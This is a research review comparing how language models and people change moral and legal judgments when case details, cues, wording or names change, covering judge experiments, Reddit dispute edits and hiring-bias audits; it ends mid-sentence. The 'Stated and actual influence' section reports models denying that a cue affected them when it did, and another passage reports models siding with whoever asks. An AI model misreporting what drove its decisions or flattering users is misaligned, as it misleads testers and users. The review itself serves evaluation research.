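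They present this technique, *activation steering*, as a way to adjust how sensitive a model is to context. But because of the weighting, the average may represent willingness to break rules more than anything about family or suffering. Dilemmas in which a family tie is a reason to keep the rule could test this. If the technique made the model more willing to break the rule there too, it would be adjusting the model's strictness about rules rather than its sensitivity to family ties.

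The variations also differ in how much new information they contain. The researchers meant to keep the outcomes fixed, but "further crimes by the gang" is a new outcome that the base version doesn't mention. The screams may add nothing, since most readers would already assume that hostages are terrified. A cleaner experiment would state the same degree of suffering plainly in one version and vividly in the other. The models had probably been reacting to the wording if the shift remained, and to information about the suffering if it disappeared.

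None of these controls would establish how large the shifts should be. People's shifts only describe how people judge, and Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating human judgment as an ideal, partly because people favour those close to them. A strict utilitarian would prefer the Qwen models' average relational shift of 0.03 to people's 0.12, but someone who believes in special duties to family might reasonably prefer the human figure.

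### Precedent and sympathy in court

Law gives testers a firmer standard because legal rules specify many of the facts that should matter. Testers can also vary a relevant factor and an irrelevant one independently in the same case. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) did this in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, in which 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. A precedent either supported or opposed the lower court's decision, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic.

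The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character. When 91 students from elite American law schools did the same experiment, they showed the opposite pattern.

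Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Who decided | Effect of the precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | 45-point difference |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | Little or none |

Tech.co's *Study*, a news article about the experiment, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent over 90% of the time. If the four versions were equally common, sympathy and precedent conflicted in half of the cases. Even if all the model's departures from precedent fell in that half, it would still have followed precedent there more than 80% of the time. Posner and Saran also tried to prompt the model to decide more like the human judges, but did not succeed.

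GPT-4o responded to the relevant fact and ignored the irrelevant one, as an ideal subject of a context swap would. However, Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, and a good judge might give it only a little weight, so a strong reaction could be excessive. A tester would need to vary the precedent's strength and see whether stronger precedents had a larger effect to check whether GPT-4o was weighing it. The experiment also used only one appeal, and Spamann and Klöhn had published their design and results years before GPT-4o's training.

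The comparison with judges is less certain than the table suggests. With 31 judges divided between two kinds of precedent, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 50 percentage points or more, so the judges might have given the precedent considerable weight without the researchers detecting it. The 45-point effect of sympathy is also imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly 35 points.

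### A car accident and two states' laws

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, ran a larger experiment that did not reproduce the effect of sympathy. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a realistic car accident case. The judges had to work out whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which is called a *choice of law* question.

Klerman and Spamann varied three factors, each with two levels: the court's location (Wyoming or South Dakota), the facts linking the accident and the parties to Kansas or Nebraska, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. The court's location mattered because one state decides choice of law by a fixed *rule*, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened, and the other by a flexible *standard*, such as applying the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

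The researchers found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges and at best weak evidence that the law did. Klerman and Spamann add in their 2021 working paper that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. These judges may have thought full compensation was fair whoever the plaintiff was. If so, their sense of justice affected the result, but an experiment that varied only the parties' likeability would not detect that effect.

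Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, as Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports, and so did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The results were therefore the same in all eight versions of the case:

| Court's approach | More sympathetic party | Correct when Kansas law applied | Correct when Nebraska law applied |
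|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Plaintiff | 100% | 100% |
| Rule | Defendant | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Plaintiff | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Defendant | 100% | 100% |

Changing the applicable law completely reversed both models' decisions, while changing which party was sympathetic had no effect. Some other language models departed from the law. The judges followed the law more often when it was a rule than when it was a standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, though it acknowledges that judges who apply a standard may be using discretion that the law gives them.

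A perfect score could also hide a small effect of sympathy. Showing that GPT-5 ignores sympathy in general would require cases that are close under the law. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, 2025) has a similar problem. It asked models whether to break a contract when doing so would be economically efficient. When the contract had a clause fixing the damages in advance, models advised breaking it more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average. But the models' starting rates ranged from 3.9% to 100%, and a model already at 100% could not show any increase.

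### Where sympathy should count

Courts have strong reasons to ignore a defendant's charm when deciding whether a conviction was lawful. Two people who did the same thing should get the same answer, and a defendant cannot prepare a legal argument against being disliked. Posner is less sure that formalism is a virtue. In a 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that law students are also strict formalists and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argues that judging has always drawn on experience and social context as well as rules. Language models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which often omits what actually influenced the judge.

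The comparison with students shows that formalism isn't enough to make a good judge, but not that formalism is a fault. Students also lack experience, which could be why people don't want them as judges. The judges also didn't mention the defendant's character, which counts against the idea that their sympathy was wisdom. A judge who thinks a personal fact should affect the outcome can say so in the written reasons, where a higher court can examine it. If the reasons never mention the fact, its influence is hard to correct, even if it sometimes leads to a better result.

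Other decisions call for sympathy. A judge choosing a sentence may have to consider the offender's circumstances, and a friend giving advice should care how much someone is suffering. A charity may have to decide whether it matters that people are to blame for their own need. The test FairFund-Bench varies this factor. A personal fact can be irrelevant to whether someone broke the law but highly relevant to how others should treat them, so the tester has to specify the decision before calling a response right or wrong.

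Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether models adjust to instructions about what should count in a decision. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six vignette experiments totaling about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people.

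So the formalism in *Judge AI* may come partly from the role the prompt assigned, since one of these models was also GPT-4o. Switching between law and justice on request is useful, but many real decisions require both. A landlord may have a clear legal right to evict a tenant who is one day late with the rent, but a judge with some discretion might still allow another week. A test of this judgment needs several degrees of hardship and of legal clarity. The verdict should become more lenient as the hardship grows, and hardship should matter less as the law becomes clearer. Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's, so if a model strikes the wrong balance in a close case, it will probably do so for everyone in the same position.

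## Experiments that change details that ought not to matter

People can reasonably disagree about how far a family tie or a plea for help should change a verdict, but an irrelevant detail should not change it at all. Three studies from 2026 measured how well language models meet this standard.

### Unpleasant stories before a dilemma

Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short texts and 30 images, equal numbers of them pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one pleasant text, you enjoy a slow Saturday breakfast. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The researchers put each text before each dilemma, joined by the word "Later", and compared the answers with the answers to the dilemma alone.

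They tested GPT-4.1 and small versions of the open models Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. They calculated the probability of each answer directly from the model's output scores, so these results have no sampling noise.

In 680 ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide, the texts changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, ignoring direction:

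| Model | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.2 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.9 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

In the neutral column, a story about brushing hair moved the answers almost as much as one about a threatening drunk, so most of the effect came from adding any story at all. This is still a failure of invariance, because brushing hair has no bearing on assisted suicide. But the result gives little support to the idea that the models react to unpleasantness the way people are said to react to bad smells.

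The changes also mostly cancelled out. An unpleasant text moved Qwen's answer to a typical ambiguous dilemma by about 20 percentage points, but Qwen's average probability of choosing the first option rose only from 63% to 65%.

The direction of a change is easier to interpret in the 687 clear dilemmas, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. This table gives the average probability of choosing the right action:

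| Model | No text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

Unpleasant texts lowered Llama's score by 30 points, the largest drop of any model, but a neutral text lowered it by 21, so the unpleasantness accounts for only 9 points. In the other three models, unpleasant texts lowered the score by 3 points or less. Only Llama and Qwen showed a statistically clear difference between unpleasant and neutral texts.

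Emotion had a much larger effect when the models judged other people's behaviour. Shaw and colleagues asked them to call 500 everyday situations good, acceptable or wrong. GPT-4.1 gave "wrong" an average probability of 61% after a neutral text and 87% after an unpleasant one. For Gemma the figure rose from 47% to 99.7%, which means it had practically stopped distinguishing between the situations. It may have been judging the drunk man in the story instead of the situation that followed. A tester could check this by asking the model whose behaviour it had assessed.

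The pattern did not hold for 250 longer disputes from Reddit. Qwen blamed the narrator less often with unpleasant texts than with neutral ones (37% versus 63%), while GPT-4.1 did so slightly more often.

Another difficulty is that the prompt described "you" having an unpleasant experience and then asked what "you" would do in the dilemma. Someone in a bad mood may well be less helpful, so a model predicting that person's behaviour could reasonably lower the probability of helping. In its reasoning about one case, Qwen wrote that the user might be "in a bad mood", which supports this reading. Asking what the person *should* do would make the unpleasant experience irrelevant again.

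Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably help. With this instruction, Llama's average change in the clear dilemmas rose from 31 to 32 points. Larger models were not always steadier. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma lost 11 points after unpleasant texts, while the 4-billion-parameter version lost 2. Images had weaker effects than texts, at 7 to 17 points in ambiguous dilemmas and no more than about 3 in clear ones.

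### Small edits to Reddit disputes

Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva used longer and more natural cases in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce 11 edited versions of each post. Four models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or answered that they needed more information.

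The edits fell into three groups. *Surface edits* removed a sentence or changed or added a trivial detail, such as the weather. *Narration edits* retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. *Persuasion edits* added a sentence meant to make the narrator look better or worse. Here are the flip rates, with the share of unedited posts on which three runs of the same model did not all agree:

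| Model | Surface | Persuasion | Narration | Three runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Average | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits had little effect beyond noise. But the last column overstates the noise. It counts a post whenever any of three runs differed, while a flip means one run on the edited post differed from the majority of those three. Suppose a model gives its less common verdict in one run out of ten. Three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth will differ from their majority only 12% of the time.

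With two possible verdicts, the noise floor comparable to the flip rate is between one third and two thirds of the reported figure. For GPT-4.1, this floor is at most 2.6%, so its 7.3% flip rate after surface edits probably includes a small real effect. DeepSeek's 8.2% flip rate could be entirely noise.

Some of the surface edits may also have mattered morally. One removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a dispute about body image. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict, but one found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

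The narration result is hard to interpret. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, but the version that stayed in the first person flipped 21.3%, so most of the effect appeared without any change of narrator. Both versions replaced the forum's usual question, "Am I the asshole?", with more neutral language, and the answer labels also changed from the forum's abbreviations to terms like "At_Fault".

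Those questions can have different right answers. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault, but few people would call them an asshole. So some of the flips may be correct answers to a different question. A cleaner experiment would change the narrator and keep the question and labels fixed.

### Sentences that may be evidence

One of the persuasion edits, in which the narrator admits, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", flipped 12.1% of verdicts. But that admission is hard to call irrelevant. A single outburst might be a lapse on a bad day, but someone who has reacted this way before has had a chance to see the harm and change, which is a reason to blame them more.

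"Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is weaker evidence because the narrator's friends may have heard only one side, though they may also know the people involved better than the model does. Sentences like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, the largest such increase. "I feel like I messed up here" expresses only a feeling, although people who feel guilty sometimes have good reason to.

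Sentences in which narrators defended themselves raised the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 points, the opposite of the intended effect. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. The edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. His confidence doesn't change what he did, but it might be mild evidence that he had not listened to her, and the edit also removed a sign that he was willing to reconsider.

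Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that these flips could be a reasonable response to new information. To separate the effect of the information from that of the rhetoric, a tester could add the admission to a story that already describes several earlier outbursts. The admission would then add almost no new information, so a model responding to information should hardly change its judgment.

### Matched cues for each side

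Blandfort and colleagues used their matched cues, one for each side of every choice, to test whether models are easier to sway toward one side than the other.

The study tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B on three sets of choices. In the *triage* set, the model chose which of two groups to save, such as seven rich people or five poor ones. The *stereotype* set, from a benchmark called BBQ, asked questions such as whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, without giving enough information to answer. The last set contained 358 everyday dilemmas. The study used seven kinds of cue, including a user's preference, a claimed survey, an emotional appeal ("It would make me really happy if you favored...") and three worked examples that all favoured one side.

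| | Triage | Stereotype questions | Everyday dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift after a cue | 15.0 points | 17.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Shift when rerunning the prompt without a cue | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Apparently neutral conditions that were easier to push one way | 44% | 39% | 9% |
| Clear effects that went against the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The shifts are 5 to 14 times the noise floor, so random variation cannot explain them. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one age group in 47% of its answers to a set of stereotype questions. Adding a sentence that named the group "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favor" changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named.

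GPT-5.2's choices between young and old people show how to calculate the asymmetry. Here the cue was a sentence stating which group the user would prefer to save:

| Cue | Share choosing the young | Log-odds of choosing the young |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 0.29 |
| User prefers the young | 89.6% | 2.15 |
| User prefers the old | 69.9% | 0.84 |

The cue for the young moved the log-odds by 1.86 in the intended direction. The cue for the old was meant to lower the log-odds but raised them by 0.55, so its effect in the intended direction was −0.55. The asymmetry is the difference between the two effects, 1.86 − (−0.55), or about 2.4 in favour of the young. It would have been zero if the two cues had been equally effective.

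Any mention of the user's preference made GPT-5.2 favour the young, even when the user preferred the old. This happened in all ten rephrasings of the cue, so it was not an accident of wording. A tester who used only one cue would conclude that the model follows the user's wishes if the cue was for the young, or resists them if it was for the old.

A model that seems impartial can also respond asymmetrically to cues. Without a cue, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off saved men and women about equally often. Telling the model that it was male made no difference, but telling it that it was female led it to save the women 99% of the time. The 44% figure in the table covers 135 conditions that looked neutral without a cue, and a correction for multiple tests lowers it only to 43%. The stereotype figure is less certain because it rests on 28 conditions, and the same correction lowers it to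 29%.

An asymmetry in how models respond to cues isn't always a fault. On stereotype questions about a negative trait, models tended to choose the poorer person, and cues could push them away from that stereotype more easily than toward it. Many people would prefer such a model to one that cues sway equally in both directions.

The effects that went against the cue were concentrated in certain models. When GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, 75% of its clear effects in the triage set went against the cue, compared with 3% for DeepSeek. In these cases, the models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination. For example, some models chose to save nine Nigerians over ten Americans to avoid national bias. A cue can therefore backfire because the model treats it as an attempt to make it discriminate.

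### How irrelevant were the cues?

Some of the cues could reasonably affect the answer. Users often give a model worked examples to show what they want, so a model that copies the pattern in three examples may be doing what it was asked. Telling the model "You are a poor person" changes who is making the choice, and many people think individuals may give some priority to their own group. The emotional appeal is harder to defend as relevant, since a user's happiness is a poor reason to let one person die instead of another.

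Another problem with the stereotype questions is that Blandfort and colleagues removed the answer "unknown" to force a choice between two people. The original benchmark allows that answer, which is correct when the story doesn't give enough information to choose. In the phone example, the user claims to have seen the grandmother and grandson. If that user adds, "I personally think the answer involves young people", a model with no other evidence could reasonably choose the grandson. The large shifts on these questions are therefore weaker evidence of poor judgment than similar shifts in the triage set.

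In a small pilot study with more realistic prompts, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to first treat disaster patients arriving by private ambulance from a wealthy area or those arriving on foot from a bus station. It chose the ambulance patients 53% of the time. That share fell to 12% when the prompt said the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat the ambulance patients first, and to 19% when it said the chief preferred the bus-station patients. A hospital might want its software to follow the chief's preference or to ignore it if unexplained, but not to do the opposite.

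### Stated and actual influence

After some of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and, if so, whether it had worked. In conditions where a cue had clearly pushed the choices the wrong way, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect in 78% of the trials where it was asked.

Most of these denials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had few such trials, but in the triage set it acknowledged the cue's effect in 92% of them. The 78% figure is therefore not a general rate for language models.

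A model's denial that a cue influenced a particular choice can also be true. In the example with young and old people, the cue for the old raised the number of choices in favour of the young from 57 to 70 per hundred. As many as 57 of those 70 choices might have been the same without the cue, and for those a denial would be accurate. But the denials are misleading about how the model behaves over many runs, which is what a tester needs to know.

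Step-by-step reasoning changed which cues influenced the models' answers. In the triage set, it reduced the effects of users' preferences, emotional appeals and assigned identities by an average of 65%, though it made much less difference to them in the stereotype questions. In both sets, it more than tripled the effect of the worked examples. This may be because, in their written reasoning, models often tried to work out a hidden rule from the examples.

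The other two studies also found that reasoning did not reliably make judgments steadier. It did not make Qwen3 4B noticeably steadier in Shaw and colleagues' clear dilemmas. In the Reddit study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict across three question formats in 69% of cases with extended reasoning and 68% without it.

### Why ambiguous cases look less stable

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the unedited posts 15 times each and found that the posts with the most varied verdicts were the most likely to have their verdict flip after an edit. When the runs were almost unanimous, their statistical model predicted a flip rate of 15% to 25%. When the disagreement was equivalent to a 65–35 split between two verdicts, it predicted 35% to 55%.

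However, a model that splits 65–35 between two verdicts will give different verdicts in two runs of the same text about 45% of the time. Noise alone could therefore explain the higher flip rate in ambiguous cases. To show that editing matters more in these cases, a tester would have to compare the edited posts with repeated runs of equally ambiguous, unedited posts.

Shaw and colleagues avoided this problem by using probabilities. For every model except Llama, the changes were much larger in ambiguous dilemmas than in clear ones. But a change that looks small in percentage points can be large in log-odds. Qwen's fall from 98.3% to 95.4% in the clear dilemmas is a change of about 1.0 in log-odds, which is larger than the change when a probability falls from 65% to 45%. An irrelevant detail is certainly most likely to change the final decision in ambiguous cases, but it is less clear whether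 the detail has a stronger influence there or the case is simply closer to the point where the decision changes.

### The same case with a different question

Some of the largest changes came from altering the question without changing the case. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study by Takemoto that had asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare and compared their preferences with people's. Oh and Demberg first reproduced the study's results for Llama 2, a 2023 model. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the model's apparent preferences.

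Oh and Demberg also found that the original study had distributed the characters unevenly between the labels. If the option that spares the young is "Case 1" in 60% of dilemmas, a model that always answers "Case 1" will appear to prefer the young, even though it ignores age. When they balanced the labels, some of the preferences disappeared. The models did much better on cases without a real dilemma, where their accuracy stayed high despite changes to the prompt.

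The wording of a yes-or-no question can also improperly affect a model's answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", however the question was phrased. A tester can separate the two tendencies by asking both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?" A model that favours inaction will answer "no" and then "yes", while one that favours the word "no" will contradict itself by answering "no" to both.

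Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the format more broadly. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that normally sets the model's role, changed 22.5%. The effect varied widely between models. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's.

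The study's most quoted figure is that only 35.7% of verdicts agreed across three ways of asking. That figure appears to include a format in which the model received the post with no instructions and replied freely. When all three formats required a fixed verdict, each model gave the same verdict across them in 59% to 68% of cases.

Free replies differed from fixed verdicts 55% of the time, but some of this is because free replies are hard to classify. A separate model sorted them into the five verdicts and agreed with two human raters on only 48% and 56% of a small sample. The raters agreed with each other on 68%. Classification error is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38% to 9% as the models moved from judging the narrator to offering sympathy and practical advice.

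This fits other evidence that models tend to side with whoever is asking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a 2025 study by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, *ELEPHANT*, in which models supported both sides of the same kind of Reddit conflict in nearly half of cases, siding with whichever perspective the prompt presented. A model can consistently reassure both people if it judges that neither did anything wrong. But if one of them was clearly at fault and the model tells each that they were right, its verdict depends on who is asking.

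### Which changes mattered most

Here is a rough ranking, from the largest effect to the smallest:

| Change | Reported effect | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Free reply instead of a fixed verdict | 55% of verdicts differed | Many replies were hard to classify |
| Telling the story from the other side | Models supported both sides in nearly half of cases | Sometimes neither side is at fault |
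| Different narration | 24% flipped | The question and labels changed too |
| Order of verdict and explanation, or place of instructions | About 23% flipped | Only 100 posts, with extra ambiguous ones |
| Cue favouring one side | 12 to 18 points | Some cues contained relevant information |
| Unrelated story before the case | 10 to 21 points in ambiguous dilemmas | Neutral stories had nearly the same effect |
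| Trivial edit | 7.5% flipped | Close to the noise floor |

In the Reddit study, trivial edits had the least effect, added sentences had somewhat more, and new narration had the most. This order is the most reliable part of the ranking because the same models judged the same posts. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable.

The studies also measured different things. Suppose a change lowers the share of "wrong" verdicts in one case from 0.80 to 0.65. Shaw and colleagues' method would record a shift of 15 percentage points. A comparison of majority verdicts would record no flip, because most verdicts would still be "wrong". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's method compares one new run with the majority of three old ones. It would record a flip 38% of the time, but it would record one 26% of the time even without the change.

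Blandfort and colleagues averaged the answers across many choices before measuring the shift, so opposite changes in different choices could cancel out. Shaw and colleagues measured each dilemma separately, which prevents this. Their shifts of 10 to 21 points therefore don't show that an irrelevant story shifts answers as much as a direct appeal from the user.

The studies also used different cases and models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the posts for their format test so that four verdicts were equally common, which gave unstable verdicts more weight than they had in the full set of posts. Most of Shaw and colleagues' models were far smaller than those in the other two studies. A fair ranking would require applying every kind of change to the same cases and models, and measuring noise the same way as flips.

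## Audit studies that change who the case is about

A correspondence audit changes the race or sex of the person being judged. Unlike a mention of the weather, these details have often affected people's decisions, and the law often requires people to ignore them.

In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, one résumé at random got a name common among White Americans, such as Emily or Greg, and the other a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. They reported these callback rates in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004):

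| Résumés | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.1 points |
| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.3 points |

Applicants with White names needed about 10 applications to get one callback, and those with Black names needed about 15. A stronger résumé also seemed to help applicants with White names more, raising their callback rate by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for those with Black names. But a difference of that size could easily be chance in a study this small.

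Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. The companies contacted about 25% of applicants with White names and 23% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. The gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had almost equal contact rates overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

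### What changes when a model makes the decision

Employers in these studies never saw the same résumé under two names, because identical documents would have revealed the experiment. The researchers could therefore estimate an average gap but not how one employer would have treated the same applicant under another name. Testers can give a language model the same file under every name, in separate conversations, as often as they like, so differences between files don't affect the comparison.

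Testers need many names for each race, because names also have associations of their own. In Boston and Chicago, employers called back 2.2% of applicants named Aisha and 9.6% of those named Ebony, which was higher than the 7.9% for Emily. Some of this is chance, since each name appeared on only about 200 résumés. If the effects of individual names within each race have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a test with two names per race has a standard error of 4 points in the racial gap from the choice of names alone, however many files the model reads. With 50 names per race, it falls to 0.8 points.

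Testing one model a million times is also like sending all 83,000 applications to one company. The result may be very precise, but it describes a single decision-maker. Still, a model can matter more than any one company. An applicant whom one employer rejects because of a name can try another, but this helps much less if both employers use the same model with similar instructions.

A tester can also submit the file with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) did this and found that one Claude model rated a strong finance résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with none. A Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower with any of these names than with none. A tester who compared only the Black-named and unnamed résumés would have mistaken both effects for racial bias.

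### Conflicting results from 2023 to 2025

Early audits of language models disagreed about which groups the models favoured. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. For each decision, they described the person with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts. The model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when the prompts used names instead of explicit labels.

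The researchers had intended "yes" to be the good outcome in every question. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) later pointed out two exceptions, a question about blocking someone's calls and another about suspending an account. Two questions could hardly have produced the overall pattern, but human raters had checked only 29 of the 70.

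For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, including transcripts of video interviews, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Eight models then rated each version from 1 to 5. The models generally favoured women and candidates who were not White. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that later training meant to correct bias caused this, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

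Race and gender interacted in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, by An, Huang and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés out of 100. These are the differences from the average score of White men with otherwise similar résumés:

| | White names | Black names | Effect of a Black name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Women | +0.22 | +0.38 | +0.16 |

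The average effect of a Black name was only −0.07, because a penalty for men and a bonus for women nearly cancelled out. The model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a difference of 0.30 is equivalent to about six résumés in every hundred dropping by one five-point step. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would be hired. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of similar White men, and Black women's 1.7 points higher.

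Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about GPT-4 and five other models. They wrote 42 requests for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer someone for a bicycle, and ran each request 100 times with each of 40 names. When the request gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested an average of $74 for sellers with Black names and $154 for sellers with White names. The average for White men was $226, far above the $86 for Black men, $81 for White women and $61 for Black women.

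Naming the bicycle's make and model almost closed the racial gap ($338 versus $342), and adding its market value removed the gap. But for a house, GPT-4 offered sellers with Black names slightly more when the request had no description and about $27,000 less when it had one. Some replies included the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

The pattern had exceptions. When given no information about experience, GPT-4 suggested about $1,300 a year more for software developers with Black names than for those with White names. The 168,000 answers came from only 42 requests, which limits how far the results generalise.

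In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of their job application, without telling the models what the outcome was. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, and Hispanic men usually had the lowest rate. Differences were larger in close cases. When the prompt called applicants "somewhat qualified", Mistral 7B accepted 52.8% of White men and 42.9% of White women. It accepted at least 98% of every group when they were highly qualified and fewer than 1% when they were not qualified.

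| Audit | Models | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | For women, non-binary and non-White people; against people over 60 | Racial effects much smaller with names than with labels |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral | For women and non-White candidates | Slight to moderate |
| An, Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | For women, against Black men | −0.3 to +0.4 points out of 100 |
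| An, Acquaye and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models | Usually against Hispanic men | 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points between groups |
| Salinas and colleagues | GPT-4 and five others | Mostly against Black people and women | From nothing to half the price of a bicycle |

The audits used different models, tasks and cues, so nobody can tell from them which difference mattered most. Models may fall back on stereotypes when they have little information but slightly favour disadvantaged groups when they can read a full application. That would explain the results for the bicycle and the teaching jobs, but not GPT-3.5's lower scores for Black men with complete résumés or Claude 2.0's preference for non-White people in decisions described in a paragraph. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

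### The same group, signalled in different ways

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested the effect of the cue directly, with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts were about the user, who asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer had broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer did not depend on race or gender. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2.

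They signalled race in four ways:

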